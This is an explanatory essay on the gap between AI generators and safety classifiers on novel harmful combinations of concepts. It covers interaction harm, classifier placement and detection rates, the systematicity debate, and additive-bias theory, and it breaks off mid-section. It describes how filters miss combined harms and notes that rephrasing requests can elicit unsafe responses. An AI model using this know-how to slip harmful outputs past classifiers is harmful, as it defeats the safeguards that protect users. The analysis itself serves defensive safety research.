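# The gap between AI generators and safety classifiers on new combinations of concepts

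## What generators and safety classifiers do with combinations

A generator is a model that produces text or images from a request, such as a language model or a text-to-image model. Companies that offer generators to the public usually also run a safety classifier, a second model that labels requests, outputs or both as harmful or acceptable. Safety classifiers are also called filters or guard models. Both generators and classifiers regularly receive combinations of concepts that were not in their training data. One hypothesis in AI safety is that generators handle new combinations better than classifiers do, so a generator can produce something harmful that its classifier fails to flag. Researchers have not settled whether this is true in general, or whether such a gap would come from the two tasks themselves or only from how developers train the models.

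A syringe or some white powder alone is unremarkable, but a picture of both suggests drug use. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses this pair to illustrate its audit of image generators and filters. A generator asked for both objects has to draw each one recognizably and place them in one scene as the request describes, which it can do without representing drug use at all. The classifier has to find both objects, register how they are arranged, and connect the arrangement with injecting drugs. It can't make that connection by checking each object separately. *TIDIER* (Kaippilly Mana, Pawar and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about hateful images, which typically pair a harmless identity term with a harmless object or action. The classifier also can't just flag every picture of a syringe and white powder, because many injectable medicines come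 as a white powder that a nurse dissolves and draws up.

### How the systems work

Many image generators are diffusion models. In training, developers add noise to pictures and the network learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time (Kaippilly Mana and colleagues used 50 steps in their tests). A text encoder turns the request into numbers that guide every step towards pictures that fit the words.

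Language models use a different procedure, called autoregression. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far, and the system picks one, appends it and repeats the process. Some image generators are autoregressive too. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the image generation inside GPT-4o is autoregressive, while the company's earlier DALL·E was a diffusion model. The best guess in the newsletter Interconnects is that GPT-4o generates patches of the image from top left to bottom right, and a diffusion model then finishes the picture. In both procedures the whole request influences every step, so a request for two concepts steers each step towards both.

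The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which adds other components, including filters that block harmful inputs or outputs. A classifier can read the request before it reaches the generator, examine the output, or examine both together. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a language model compares the request with policy before anything reaches the image generator. A monitor, which is a reasoning model that handles text and images, then checks all inputs, including an uploaded picture together with the requested edit, and checks the finished picture before the user gets it.

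A classifier's position determines what information it has. One that reads only the request has no access to what the generator adds or leaves out, and one that examines only the picture has no access to the wording. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports 685 images that violated the company's policy after prompts designed to provoke violations. The prompt check caught 77.2% of them, the image check 87.3%, and the two together 96.1%. In a second mode, in which the model reasons before drawing, far fewer images broke the rules (6.7%, against 22.0%), but the two checks together caught only 87.5% of those that did, probably because the reasoning had already prevented the violations that were easiest to catch. These figures cover all kinds of forbidden content, so they give no detection rate for combinations, but they show that a classifier's score depends partly on which generator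 it is used with.

The same choice of position applies to text classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced classifiers that examined a language model's answers in isolation with ones that read each answer in its full conversation. A classifier's output is usually short. The guard model in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) returns a safe or unsafe verdict, a policy category, a confidence score for that category and any further categories that apply. Such an output does not show which concepts the classifier detected, which makes its mistakes hard to diagnose.

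### New combinations and interaction harm

A concept here is an object, attribute, relation or skill that can be combined with others. A combination is two or more concepts in one text, image or request, including the relation between them. Compositional generalization means correctly handling combinations that were absent from training when each concept in them was present. A simple example is a model that was trained on red cubes and blue spheres and then correctly handles a blue cube. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have long disputed whether neural networks do this systematically, so that the ability to handle some combinations brings with it the ability to handle others with the same parts.

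To test for it, researchers need held-out combinations, which are kept out of training. Zhang and colleagues trained two image classifiers on half of their concept pairs and tested them on the other half. Splitting individual examples at random would have been a weaker test, because different pictures of the same pair could then appear in both training and testing. Even the stricter split keeps the pairs out of only the last round of training, so the classifiers may have seen them earlier. The opening example, a syringe beside white powder, is a harmful combination, but it may not have been new to the generator, because it has very likely appeared in the web images that commercial generators learn from.

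Interaction harm is harm that is present in a combination and absent from each of its concepts taken alone. Zhang and colleagues write this with an ideal safety judge $F$, which gives 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe. For two concepts $v_1$ and $v_2$ and a generation system $G$, the condition is

$$F(v_1)=1,\quad F(v_2)=1,\quad F(G(v_1 \oplus v_2))=0,$$

where $\oplus$ stands for putting the two into one scene. The ideal judge is supposed to match both platform policy and human judgement, which do not always agree, and the formula inherits whatever is vague in them.

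The definition also covers two different kinds of pairs. Zhang and colleagues' list includes a flame with a school, and anyone who knows what fire does to buildings can work out why that is alarming. It also includes a banana with milk, as sexual innuendo. This works more like an idiom, because knowing about bananas and milk isn't enough to work out the sexual meaning. A classifier with perfect compositional generalization could still miss idiomatic harms.

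### Why a list of bad combinations cannot be complete

Suppose a company draws up a vocabulary of 1,000 concepts and wants to list every harmful combination. The number of pairs is

$$\binom{1000}{2} = \frac{1000 \times 999}{2} = 499{,}500,$$

and the number of triples is 166,167,000. At ten seconds per judgement, one reviewer would get through the pairs in about 1,390 hours, which is less than a year of full-time work. The triples would take some 230 working years. And 1,000 concepts is a small vocabulary. Ten thousand give almost 50 million pairs and about 167 billion triples.

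These counts leave out relations, such as whether a dog is in a car or in front of it. If order matters and there are 20 possible relations, the 1,000 concepts yield nearly 20 million combinations of two concepts and a relation.

Most of these combinations are harmless or senseless, but listing the few that matter requires judging the candidates, and the answers change. Zhang and colleagues, who collected 51 pairs, point out that a new meme or cultural association can turn a harmless pair into a harmful one. Kaippilly Mana and colleagues built a graph of hateful concepts with 31 patterns for harmful combinations (7 written by hand, 24 mined from collections of hate speech). They accept that no fixed graph can list everything, and they add a procedure that proposes new entries for human review.

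Both the classifier and the generator have to generalize beyond their examples, because neither one's training data can contain most triples. Combination coverage, the share of possible combinations that appear in training, is low for both once combinations get long, and it can stay low even as the number of examples grows enormously. Compositional generalization therefore matters for safety, but low coverage is no reason to expect either the classifier or the generator to be better at it.

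### Measuring the gap

The generator-classifier gap puts a number on the difference. Take a set of held-out harmful combinations. Let $g$ be the share that the generator produces correctly, and let $d(\alpha)$ be the share that the classifier flags when its threshold is set so that it wrongly flags a fraction $\alpha$ of harmless cases. Then

$$\text{gap}(\alpha) = g - d(\alpha).$$

If a generator produces 180 of 200 such combinations and its classifier flags 120 at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the gap is 90% minus 60%, or 30 percentage points. The gap can also be negative, for instance when a weak generator fails to produce the scene but the classifier still flags the request.

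The figure means little without a stated false-alarm rate, because a classifier can avoid every miss by flagging everything. In practice the false-alarm rate has to be very low. Cunningham and colleagues report that their system refuses 0.05% of exchanges in production traffic. The harmless test cases should also include scenes with the same concepts, such as the nurse preparing an injection, because otherwise a classifier could score well by flagging every syringe.

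The gap is also not quite the same as the share of harmful outputs that get past the classifier. In the example, the generator produces 180 of the 200 combinations and the classifier misses 80. Between 60 and 80 combinations are both produced and missed, depending on how much the two groups overlap.

### Realizing, identifying and judging

The gap compares a generator that has one task with a classifier that has two. The generator has to realize the combination, meaning that all the concepts appear in the requested relation. The classifier has to identify the concepts and how they relate, and then judge that the combination is harmful. Suppose a generator realizes 95% of harmful combinations, and a classifier identifies 95% of them but judges only 70% of those it identifies to be harmful. The classifier then flags 66.5% of the combinations, and the gap is 28.5 percentage points, even though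 the classifier identifies combinations as often as the generator realizes them.

A failure of judgement may come from missing social knowledge, so it doesn't prove that the classifier handles combinations badly. Someone who had never heard of injecting drugs could describe the syringe and the powder perfectly and find nothing wrong. Another pair on Zhang and colleagues' list, a pig and a mosque, is offensive only to people who know how Islam regards pigs. One way to find out what went wrong is to have the model describe the picture. If the description is right but the verdict is wrong, identification was not the problem. Another way is to add the missing fact to the classifier's policy and test it again.

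Experiments with harmless material, such as coloured shapes in various positions, avoid this difficulty because they require no judgement. They compare realization with identification, which is the fair comparison for studying compositional generalization. However, they cannot show how well a deployed filter performs, because a deployed filter does have to judge. Audits of real filters include judgement but mix it with identification unless they measure the two separately. Zhang and colleagues partly make this kind of separation for generators. They count an image as a violation only if it shows both concepts and is unsafe as a whole, and their automatic evaluator has separate outputs for the concepts and for safety, so an image that fails to show the concepts is not mistaken for safe behaviour.

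### The two questions

The gap may be structural, meaning that it would remain even if generators and classifiers had equal data, size and effort, because the two tasks differ. Equal data means that both are trained on the same combinations and tested on the same held-out ones. Equal size means similar parameter counts and computation. Effort includes engineering work and computation at the time of use, which accounts for an increasing share of recent capability gains, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The classifier must also have the social knowledge that the judgement requires, or the test must not require that judgement.

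Deployed products meet almost none of these conditions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says its current classifier system requires about 1% more compute. The system saves compute by screening all traffic with a lightweight probe of Claude's internal activations and passing only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. A gap between a large generator and a filter with so little compute would be a real safety problem but poor evidence of a structural gap.

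Labels are a borderline case between training and task. A full caption carries far more information about a picture than a safe or unsafe label does, so a generator and a classifier trained on the same number of pictures do not get the same amount of information. If richer labels close the gap, it seems right to attribute the gap to training, because the classifier's task has stayed the same.

The idea that safety might lag behind capability in this way has a precedent in *Jailbroken* (Wei et al., 2023), which proposed that safety training generalizes less widely than the capabilities a model acquires in pretraining. That proposal concerned a model's own refusals. Later work on refusals gives some reason to look for the cause in training before the task itself. *SG-Bench* (2024) observes that developers design safety training for generation and leave out tests of discrimination, or telling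 safe from unsafe. *Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang et al., 2026) moved safety training to an earlier stage, alongside general reasoning, and found that its effects largely survived later training that contained no safety data. Neither result concerns held-out combinations or a separate classifier, so the support is indirect.

The other question is whether the gap grows as developers scale the generator, the classifier, or both. If only the generator grows, the gap should widen, at least until the generator can produce nearly every combination and has no room left to improve. If only the classifier grows, the gap should narrow. Scaling both in step is more informative, because a gap that still widened would mean that generators gain more from scale than classifiers do, and that matching budgets would not be enough for classifiers to keep up.

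The gap can widen even as the classifier improves. If a generator's success rate on new combinations rises from 50% to 95% and its classifier's rises from 40% to 75%, the gap doubles from 10 points to 20 while the classifier's misses fall from 60% to 25%. Studies of scale therefore need to report both rates as well as the difference. They also need to distinguish adding examples from adding combinations, since training a classifier on a million more pictures of the same 51 pairs adds data but hardly any coverage.

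## The dispute over systematicity in neural networks

The idea that a system able to handle some combinations should also handle others made of the same parts comes from a debate about the human mind. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that this property, systematicity, counts against connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind with neural networks. If they are right about why minds are systematic, the same internal structure should help a system both produce and recognize new combinations, and a lasting gap between generators and classifiers would need a special explanation.

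### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

Their best-known example is a pair of sentences. No native speaker of English can say that John loves the girl and yet has no idea how to say that the girl loves John. Someone who had memorized an enormous phrase book could have exactly that gap, because a person can learn one page of a phrase book without the others. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
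2. Thinking something means being in a state that represents it. Connectionists agree.
3. The best explanation of systematicity is that the two representations have the same parts (John, the girl, loving) in different arrangements, and that mental processes respond to the arrangement.
4. Representations in a connectionist network have no parts in this sense. Each node stands for something, and the only relations between nodes are causal ones: they excite or inhibit one another. A network with a node for "John loves the girl" needs no node for the reverse.
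5. So the mind is not a connectionist network at the level where it represents things. A network could still be the machinery on which a system of structured symbols runs.

The argument depends mainly on its third and fourth steps. *Some theoretical and empirical background to Fodor's systematicity arguments* connects such arguments with inference to the best explanation, so an equally good rival explanation would defeat them. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a designer could give a network a node for "b loves a" wherever it has one for "a loves b". But they object that nothing about networks makes this happen, so gaps should be normal, and a connectionist has to name a mechanism that prevents them.

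Fodor and Pylyshyn extend the argument to perception and to animals without language. An animal with an unsystematic mind might be "aRb sighted but bRa blind", where R is some relation between a and b. It could learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, but never the one in which the triangle is larger. They call the matter empirical and bet that such animals are rare. A classifier that recognized a dog in front of a car but not a car in front of a dog would have the same defect.

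The argument also exempts vocabulary and idioms, which aren't systematic. A person can know the word "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer". Knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" mean doesn't help with "kicked the bucket", because the words don't contribute their usual meanings there. Harmful pairs that work like idioms, such as the banana with milk, are exempt for the same reason.

### The replies

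McLaughlin's *Systematicity redux* describes the challenge to connectionists as a dilemma. If they can't explain why thought is systematic, their theory is inadequate, and if they explain it by building a symbol system out of a network, they have no alternative to symbol systems. Smolensky's *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990) gave networks a way to represent structure without a separate node for each sentence. His method represents each concept and each role as a vector, which is a list of numbers. It multiplies every number in a concept's vector by every number in its role's vector, then adds together the results for all the concept-role pairs.

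A toy version shows how this works. Let John be $j=(1,0)$ and the girl $g=(0,1)$, and let the roles of lover and beloved be $r_1=(1,0)$ and $r_2=(0,1)$. Leaving out the verb, the two sentences become

$$j\otimes r_1+g\otimes r_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad g\otimes r_1+j\otimes r_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Adding the vectors for John and the girl would give $(1,1)$ for both sentences, which doesn't show who loves whom. The products give a different matrix for each sentence, and multiplying either matrix by $r_1$ gives the lover's vector. With longer vectors, each concept can be a pattern over many units that other concepts also use. The calculation still works exactly if the role vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other.

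Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in a 1990 reply, quoted in Chalmers (1993), *Connectionism and compositionality*, that the possibility of a systematic network was never in doubt. They argued that the same architecture would equally allow a network in which the ability to represent "a loves b" came with the ability to represent the last of the Mohicans. They wanted an explanation of why we find only systematic minds. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, still held that Smolensky's solution did not work.

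Chalmers thinks it is irrelevant that a neural network can be wired in a way that isn't systematic, because a human brain with different wiring might not be systematic either. In his view, a complete theory must identify a property that makes a network systematic and explain how ordinary development produces networks with that property. He thought connectionists had identified the property but had not explained how it develops. For artificial networks, that explanation would need to show which training data and task reliably produce a systematic network.

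Chalmers also argues that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument against networks proves too much, because it applies even to a network that implements a symbol system. Everyone agrees that a network can do this, and such a network does have structured representations. He attributes the mistake to their assumption that each concept has a fixed location in the network. That assumption fails if the pattern for "John" can change with John's role in the sentence, as it does in Smolensky's scheme.

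Chalmers backed this up with an experiment. Five subjects, five verbs and five objects gave 125 active sentences, such as "John loves Michael", and 125 passive counterparts. One network learned to compress every sentence into 13 numbers and to unpack it again. A second network learned to turn the compressed active sentence into the compressed passive one, using 75 pairs. It converted the remaining 50 active sentences correctly, and conversion from passive to active was equally accurate. The conversion never unpacked the sentence into words, which Chalmers takes as evidence of a structure-sensitive process that does not merely imitate symbol manipulation. The experiment was a modest test of novelty, because the compressing network had trained on all 250 sentences and the converting network on more than half of the pairs.

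Other critics denied that thought is as systematic as Fodor and Pylyshyn assume. According to *Connectionism and the language of thought*, some connectionists declined the challenge because they considered the alleged regularities spurious. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, point out that world knowledge interferes with people's judgements of whether an argument is logically valid, and with language models' judgements too. Fodor and Pylyshyn's answer to this kind of evidence is that limits of memory and attention can hide an underlying ability, which is how they explain the difficulty of sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". This explanation is reasonable for that sentence, but it can excuse almost any failure unless the limits are specified beforehand, and defenders of neural networks can use it too.

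### How new is a new combination?

Much of the early disagreement arose because people meant different things by "new". *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning* (Hadley, 1992) therefore distinguished three levels of systematicity by how far the test sentences depart from the training sentences. Researchers usually cite Hadley's 1994 version of the scheme.

| Level | What the system can handle | Example |
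|---|---|---|
| Weak | New sentences in which every word keeps a position it had in training | "Mary loves John", after "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim" |
| Quasi | The same, with one sentence inside another, provided each inner word had that position in a simple training sentence | "Bob knows that Mary saw Tom", after "Jane saw Tom" |
| Strong | Words in positions they never had in training | "This otter is chasing the other one", after only "This is an otter" |

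The otter example is Hadley's. A child at the zoo learns the word "otter" when her mother points to one, and soon uses it as the subject of a sentence. His 1992 definition of strong systematicity doesn't require sentences inside sentences, but the 1994 version does, according to the summary in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025).

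Hadley applied the scheme to a network by St. John and McClelland that assigned meanings to simple sentences. They trained it on 1,750 of 2,000 possible sentences, and it interpreted 97% of the other 250 correctly. But each noun or verb fills a given position in 200 of the 2,000 sentences. If the test sentences were chosen at random, as Hadley thinks likely, every word had almost certainly appeared in every position during training. The result is therefore good evidence of weak systematicity but doesn't support anything stronger.

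The same problem can distort a comparison between a generator and a classifier. The generator's training data might include each object in every role, so that its test only requires pairing two of them in a new way, while the classifier is tested on an object in a role that never appeared in its training data. The generator's test would be much easier, so a gap between their scores would partly reflect the choice of test.

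### From SCAN to meta-learning

In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni built SCAN, a data set that let researchers control how test commands differed from training commands. It contains all 20,910 commands that a small grammar can make from 13 words, each paired with the sequence of actions it calls for. For instance, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means two left turns, a jump and three steps of walking. Lake and Baroni split the commands into training and test sets in several ways. One split was random, and another reserved the commands with the longest action sequences for the test. In a third, one word appeared in training only as a command by itself. A network might be trained on "run" alone and on "look twice and jump", for example, and then tested on "run twice and jump".

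The random division is an easier test than it looks. Vegner and colleagues point out that even when training leaves out 98% of the commands, each test command without an "and" still occurs in the training set about eight times on average, mostly as part of longer commands. They suspect that success on this division requires only weak systematicity. They think the longer sequences need at least quasi-systematicity, and that the isolated word is meant to test strong systematicity without nested sentences. Lake and Baroni's networks did well on the random division but failed badly on longer sequences and on some isolated words. Griffiths and colleagues, who include Lake, conclude more broadly from this line of work that training on perfectly systematic data does not by itself produce systematic generalization, and that newer architectures alone haven't fixed that.

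In their 2023 study, Lake and Baroni instead changed the training. They used meta-learning, in which a network practises on many small learning problems so that it gets better at learning new ones. Each problem, or episode, had its own hidden grammar that turned strings of made-up words into strings of coloured dots, using eight words and six colours. Some words named a colour, and others named an operation, such as repeating what came before or swapping two parts. The network received a few worked examples and had to produce the dots for new strings. It was a standard transformer, the architecture behind most language models, and trained on 100,000 episodes. Lake and Baroni reported that it matched or exceeded people at systematic generalization in their tests, and presented this as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

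If that is right, it supplies some of what Chalmers found missing, namely a training procedure that produces systematic behaviour without building symbols into the network. It would also suggest that the right kind of training might make a classifier better at handling new combinations of concepts.

### The 2025 exchange

In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) reexamined the trained network and disagreed. Lake and Baroni had tested it on new combinations of familiar grammar rules, but 179 of the 200 validation episodes used a combination of operations that already occurred in training, if one ignores which made-up word names which operation. The network may therefore have memorized patterns of operations and needed only to work out from the examples which word went with which operation.

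Woydt and colleagues then ran every test question ten times. In the three worst episodes, the network answered only 41%, 52% and 54% correctly. In the worst, "fep" meant "twice" and "gazzer" meant "thrice", but the network often treated both as "thrice". In the only example with "fep", one colour followed by "gazzer" and then "fep" gave six dots. Two words for "thrice" would have given nine, so the example was enough to rule out the mistake. In another episode, the network mostly grouped the words in a consistent but unintended way, then grouped them differently on a very similar question.

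Woydt and colleagues care most about that last kind of error. A network that consistently misreads a rule may be systematically applying a wrong assumption, whereas an erratic slip suggests that it isn't applying a rule at all. They hold that a successful meta-learning system must consistently avoid erratic errors. They also criticize the network for answering in one pass, without checking its guess against the examples, and they see progress in language models that reason in steps.

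The examples show that the network failed to use evidence it was given. The percentages are harder to interpret because they describe the three worst episodes, not typical performance. The network was also small and built for a single kind of puzzle, so its mistakes are weak evidence about large language models, particularly those released since.

Griffiths and colleagues look mainly at those larger models and reach a different conclusion. They distinguish the problem a mind solves (the computational level) from the steps and representations it uses to solve it (the algorithmic level). Cognitive scientists have long inferred from the way people combine ideas that the mind uses symbols at the algorithmic level. Griffiths and colleagues argue that this inference no longer works, because neural networks now show much of the same behaviour without built-in symbols. About 67% of the sentences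 generated by GPT-2, an early language model, had a syntactic structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. Image generators can draw a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square, though they still make mistakes with rare combinations.

They still see a use for symbolic descriptions. Language, code and mathematics are symbolic systems that the networks learn from, so a description of those systems still explains what the networks are approximating. They also don't think the networks have become fully systematic. In one of their counterexamples, changing the capitalization, spelling or tone of a dangerous request can lead a language model to respond unsafely, behavior they call more piecemeal than systematic.

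The two groups partly disagree about the standard for judging networks. Griffiths and colleagues want to judge them by the same evidence as people, who also rely on heuristics and make mistakes. Woydt and colleagues ask for consistency that people might not always reach either. The comparison with people seems fairer for a theory of the human mind. But a safety classifier has a different job, and an erratic miss can be harmful even if a human reviewer would sometimes make it too.

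### Behaviour and representation

Both groups want researchers to look inside the networks, because good behaviour on a test does not establish what a network represents. Vegner and colleagues use the term behavioural systematicity for the ability to give correct answers across related combinations. A network has representational systematicity if its internal states have reusable parts and a structure that later processing can use. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued about representations, while most later tests have measured behaviour.

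Behaviour can look systematic without coming from the ability being tested. Psychologists used a matching task to test whether animals grasp the relations "same" and "different", but some animals solved it by responding to how varied a set of items was, without comparing the items. SCAN has a similar weakness. Vegner and colleagues cite work by Bastings and others in which simple modelling tricks gave good scores without structured representations.

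A child or a network may also fail a test of systematicity despite having the underlying ability. The child may be distracted, and a later component of the network may fail to use its well-structured representations. *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (Duneau, 2025) compared two kinds of model assembled from word modules according to the grammar of the text, one made of quantum circuits and the other of neural networks. Built-in structure evidently didn't guarantee equally systematic behaviour, since their scores differed by at least 10% on systematicity but were within 5% of each other on two other tests of compositional generalization.

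Duneau's definitions make the difference precise. Let $M$ be the model, $T$ the correct answers, $S$ the training texts and $S^*$ all the texts that the same parts and rules can form. The model generalizes compositionally if being right on the training texts ensures that it is right on all of them:

$$M|_S=T|_S\;\Rightarrow\;M|_{S^*}=T|_{S^*}.$$

This concerns only inputs and outputs. Compositional internal structure also requires the model to actually assemble its answer from the meanings of the parts, so that a researcher can inspect each part separately.

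The definition also assumes that the correct answers follow from the parts and the rules. For interaction harm, the safety labels of the parts are not enough. A syringe, white powder and a bandage are all safe alone, but a syringe with white powder may be harmful while a syringe with a bandage is not. A rule that uses only the labels must give both pairs the same answer, because both are "safe" and "safe". To tell them apart, the rule would need more information about the objects and knowledge of the world.

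### Does producing imply understanding?

Fodor and Pylyshyn say that the ability to "produce/understand" some sentences is bound up with the ability to "produce/understand" certain others. The connection they assert is between sentences, so someone who can produce "John loves the girl" can also produce "The girl loves John", and the same holds for understanding. Fodor and Pylyshyn don't say that whoever can produce a sentence can understand it, although their wording can suggest this. A system that could produce both sentences and understand neither would satisfy the definition for production.

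The further premise that producing and understanding draw on the same representations would connect the two abilities. Fodor and Pylyshyn come close to this premise for a single mind. They assume that people use sentences to express thoughts and that understanding a sentence involves having the thought it expresses. They also hold that an animal's representational capacities affect what it can perceive as well as what it can think. On these assumptions, a mind with structured representations should be able to use them for both producing and understanding.

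Even then, performance need not be equal. Hadley describes young children who cannot yet produce sentences of several words but can often obey simple commands that contain a familiar word in a position new to them. Their understanding is ahead of their production, the opposite of the gap that worries safety researchers. This difference does not show that the children have two separate systems of concepts, since it may come from the added demands of speaking.

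In most deployed systems, the generator and its classifier are separate networks with different data, sizes and training. A stable gap between them therefore doesn't show that systematicity belongs to a trained task rather than to a model as a whole. If one handles new combinations and the other doesn't, the simplest description is that one network is more systematic than the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn could accept that description, and so could their critics.

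The inference is stronger when one network does both jobs, such as a language model that writes a description of a scene and also judges whether a scene is harmful. If it reliably generated new combinations but could not identify the same ones, its systematicity would at least depend on the task. Researchers would still have to find where the failure occurs. Vegner and colleagues warn that one unsystematic component before the output can hide structure earlier in the system, and work on parsing has located failures in the decoder, the part that writes the answer.

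Separate networks can also be informative if researchers match their data, size and training effort. Suppose researchers train many such pairs, one network to generate and the other to recognize, and the generators consistently do better on the same held-out combinations. The training task would then be a plausible cause, and the gap would be structural in the sense that matters for safety. In Chalmers's terms, learning to generate would be the kind of development that more reliably produces a systematic network. The philosophical argument doesn't predict this result, since it gives no reason why one task should produce better structure than the other.

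A more direct test would let the classifier read the generator's internal states, as the probe in Anthropic's classifier system reads Claude's. If this classifier identified new combinations that an equally capable separate classifier missed, the generator's representations would contain usable structure that the separate classifier had not learned. If it did no better, the result would be harder to interpret, because the generator might lack that structure or represent it in a form the probe could not read.

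## Mathematical reasons why recognition might generalize less easily than generation

Several mathematical results give reasons to expect better structure from generation than from recognition, whereas the dispute over systematicity gives none. Some concern the difference between generating a combination and judging it, and others concern the difference between generating it and only identifying what it contains. These two comparisons are easy to confuse because the same small piece of algebra appears in both.

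### Three pictures that fix a fourth

Let $z_1$ be 1 if a picture contains a syringe and 0 if it doesn't, and let $z_2$ do the same for white powder. Suppose each concept makes its own contribution to the picture:

$$f(z_1,z_2)=a(z_1)+b(z_2).$$

Here $a$, $b$ and $f$ are lists of pixel values, added pixel by pixel. A generator has learned to draw an empty table, a table with a syringe and a table with powder, but it has never seen the syringe and the powder together. If the generator also has this additive form, the three pictures fix the fourth:

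$$f(1,1)=f(1,0)+f(0,1)-f(0,0).$$

In other words, the combined picture is the syringe picture plus the powder picture minus the picture of the empty table, which would otherwise count twice. For example, if a pixel where the syringe lies has brightness 60 in the syringe picture and 10 in the other two, its brightness in the combined picture is $60+10-10=60$, the same as in the syringe picture.

Now let $h$ be the harm label, which is 1 when both objects are present and 0 otherwise. The classifier has seen the same three pictures, all with the label "safe". The same rule gives

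$$h(1,1)=h(1,0)+h(0,1)-h(0,0)=0+0-0=0,$$

so the classifier predicts "safe" for the syringe with the powder. The correct function is the product $z_1z_2$, and no sum with one term per concept can equal it. An additive bias, meaning a tendency to learn additive functions, therefore helps the generator and misleads the classifier.

The example favours the generator in one respect. Given the additive form, the three pictures are enough to draw the fourth, but the three labels don't determine the fourth label, as the earlier comparison with a bandage showed.

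A fairer test would ask the classifier only which objects are present. Its outputs for the three seen pictures are $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the additive rule correctly gives $(1,0)+(0,1)-(0,0)=(1,1)$ for the fourth. The generator can also lose its advantage, for instance if the syringe lies half buried in the powder, because the picture is then no longer a sum of separate contributions.

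### How networks fill in unseen combinations

Some models provably fill gaps in this additive way. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, studied kernel models, which predict from weighted similarities to the training examples and approximate some very wide neural networks. For inputs with two components, such a model can learn any answers at all on the training pairs, because its output there is

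$$f_1(z_1)+f_2(z_2)+f_{12}(z_1,z_2),$$

with a separate term for each pair. On a pair that was absent from training, the last term drops out and only the sum remains. With three components, the model keeps the terms for any pairs it has seen. A classifier that had learned to flag a syringe with powder in a kitchen would have a term for that pair to use in a park.

The proof assumes that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share, not on how alike the components themselves are. A real classifier that had learned to flag a syringe with brown powder might also flag white powder because the two powders look alike.

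Lippl and Stachenfeld also trained several kinds of deep network on combinations of small images, such as handwritten digits, and found that an additive description with terms for the seen combinations predicted the networks' answers well. But such a description can solve these tasks, so the experiments don't show what a deep network does when the right answer depends on an unseen interaction. Even on one of these tasks, adding the values of two digits, the networks' answers for unseen pairs were too close to zero. According to the theory, this happens because a model stores part of each training answer in the term for that particular pair, and loses that part when the pair is new.

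Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, found a related bias in functions of yes-or-no inputs. In their example, three voters vote $+1$ or $-1$, and voters 1 and 2 never both vote $-1$ during training. The majority is

$$\tfrac12(x_1+x_2+x_3-x_1x_2x_3),$$

but a network with this bias learns

$$\tfrac12(x_1+x_2+2x_3-x_1x_3-x_2x_3).$$

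The two functions agree on every vote in the training data, but the learned one has no term for the product of all three votes. If voters 1 and 2 do both vote $-1$ and voter 3 votes $+1$, the majority is $-1$ and the learned function gives $+1$. Abbe and colleagues proved that three simple kinds of network learn the function that puts the least weight on high-order products, and they observed the same tendency in transformers. For the three safe labels in the syringe example, that function is the constant "safe".

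This tendency can disappear when inputs take more than two values and enter the network as plain integers, as Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024) showed in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*. Modern classifiers take pixels and word embeddings as input, so these theorems describe a risk but can't be used to predict how often a deployed filter will fail.

### Why an encoder is harder to constrain than a decoder

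None of this gives generation an advantage in the fairer test, where the model only has to identify the objects. In *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2026) argue that an asymmetry remains even in that test. They compare a decoder network, which turns concepts into a picture, with an encoder network, which turns a picture back into concepts.

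They describe each picture $x$ as the output of a true generator $f$, so that $x=f(z)$. The input $z=(z_1,\dots,z_K)$ consists of slots, each a list of numbers that describes one concept, such as a penguin or a desert. Seen combinations are those in the training pictures, while unseen combinations consist of slot values that all appear in training, but never together. For example, a model might have seen penguins in snow and camels in the desert, and then be given a penguin in the desert. Recognition succeeds if the model recovers the slots, in any order and in any equivalent code.

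Without some restriction on $f$, neither approach could work, since two generators might draw identical pictures for every seen combination and different ones for the rest. Brady and colleagues therefore assume that concepts interact only in a limited way:

$$f(z)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}f^k(z_k)+\sum_{|\alpha|\le n}c_\alpha z^\alpha.$$

In the first sum, each concept makes its own contribution. The second sum is a polynomial, which can multiply numbers from different slots up to a total degree of $n$. When $n=1$ there are no such products, and the generator is additive, as in the syringe example. In that case, for any two different slots $k$ and $l$,

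$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial z_k\,\partial z_l}=0.$$

This cross-derivative condition means the effect of changing the penguin doesn't depend on the background. It is the continuous version of $f(1,1)-f(1,0)-f(0,1)+f(0,0)=0$. A designer can impose it on a decoder by building the decoder as a sum of separate networks, one per slot, or by penalizing nonzero cross-derivatives during training. The penalty can cover unseen combinations too, because the designer can feed any combination of slot values into the decoder.

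The matching condition on an encoder is less convenient. A small case, adapted from the appendix of Brady and colleagues, has two slots of one number each and a picture with two pixels:

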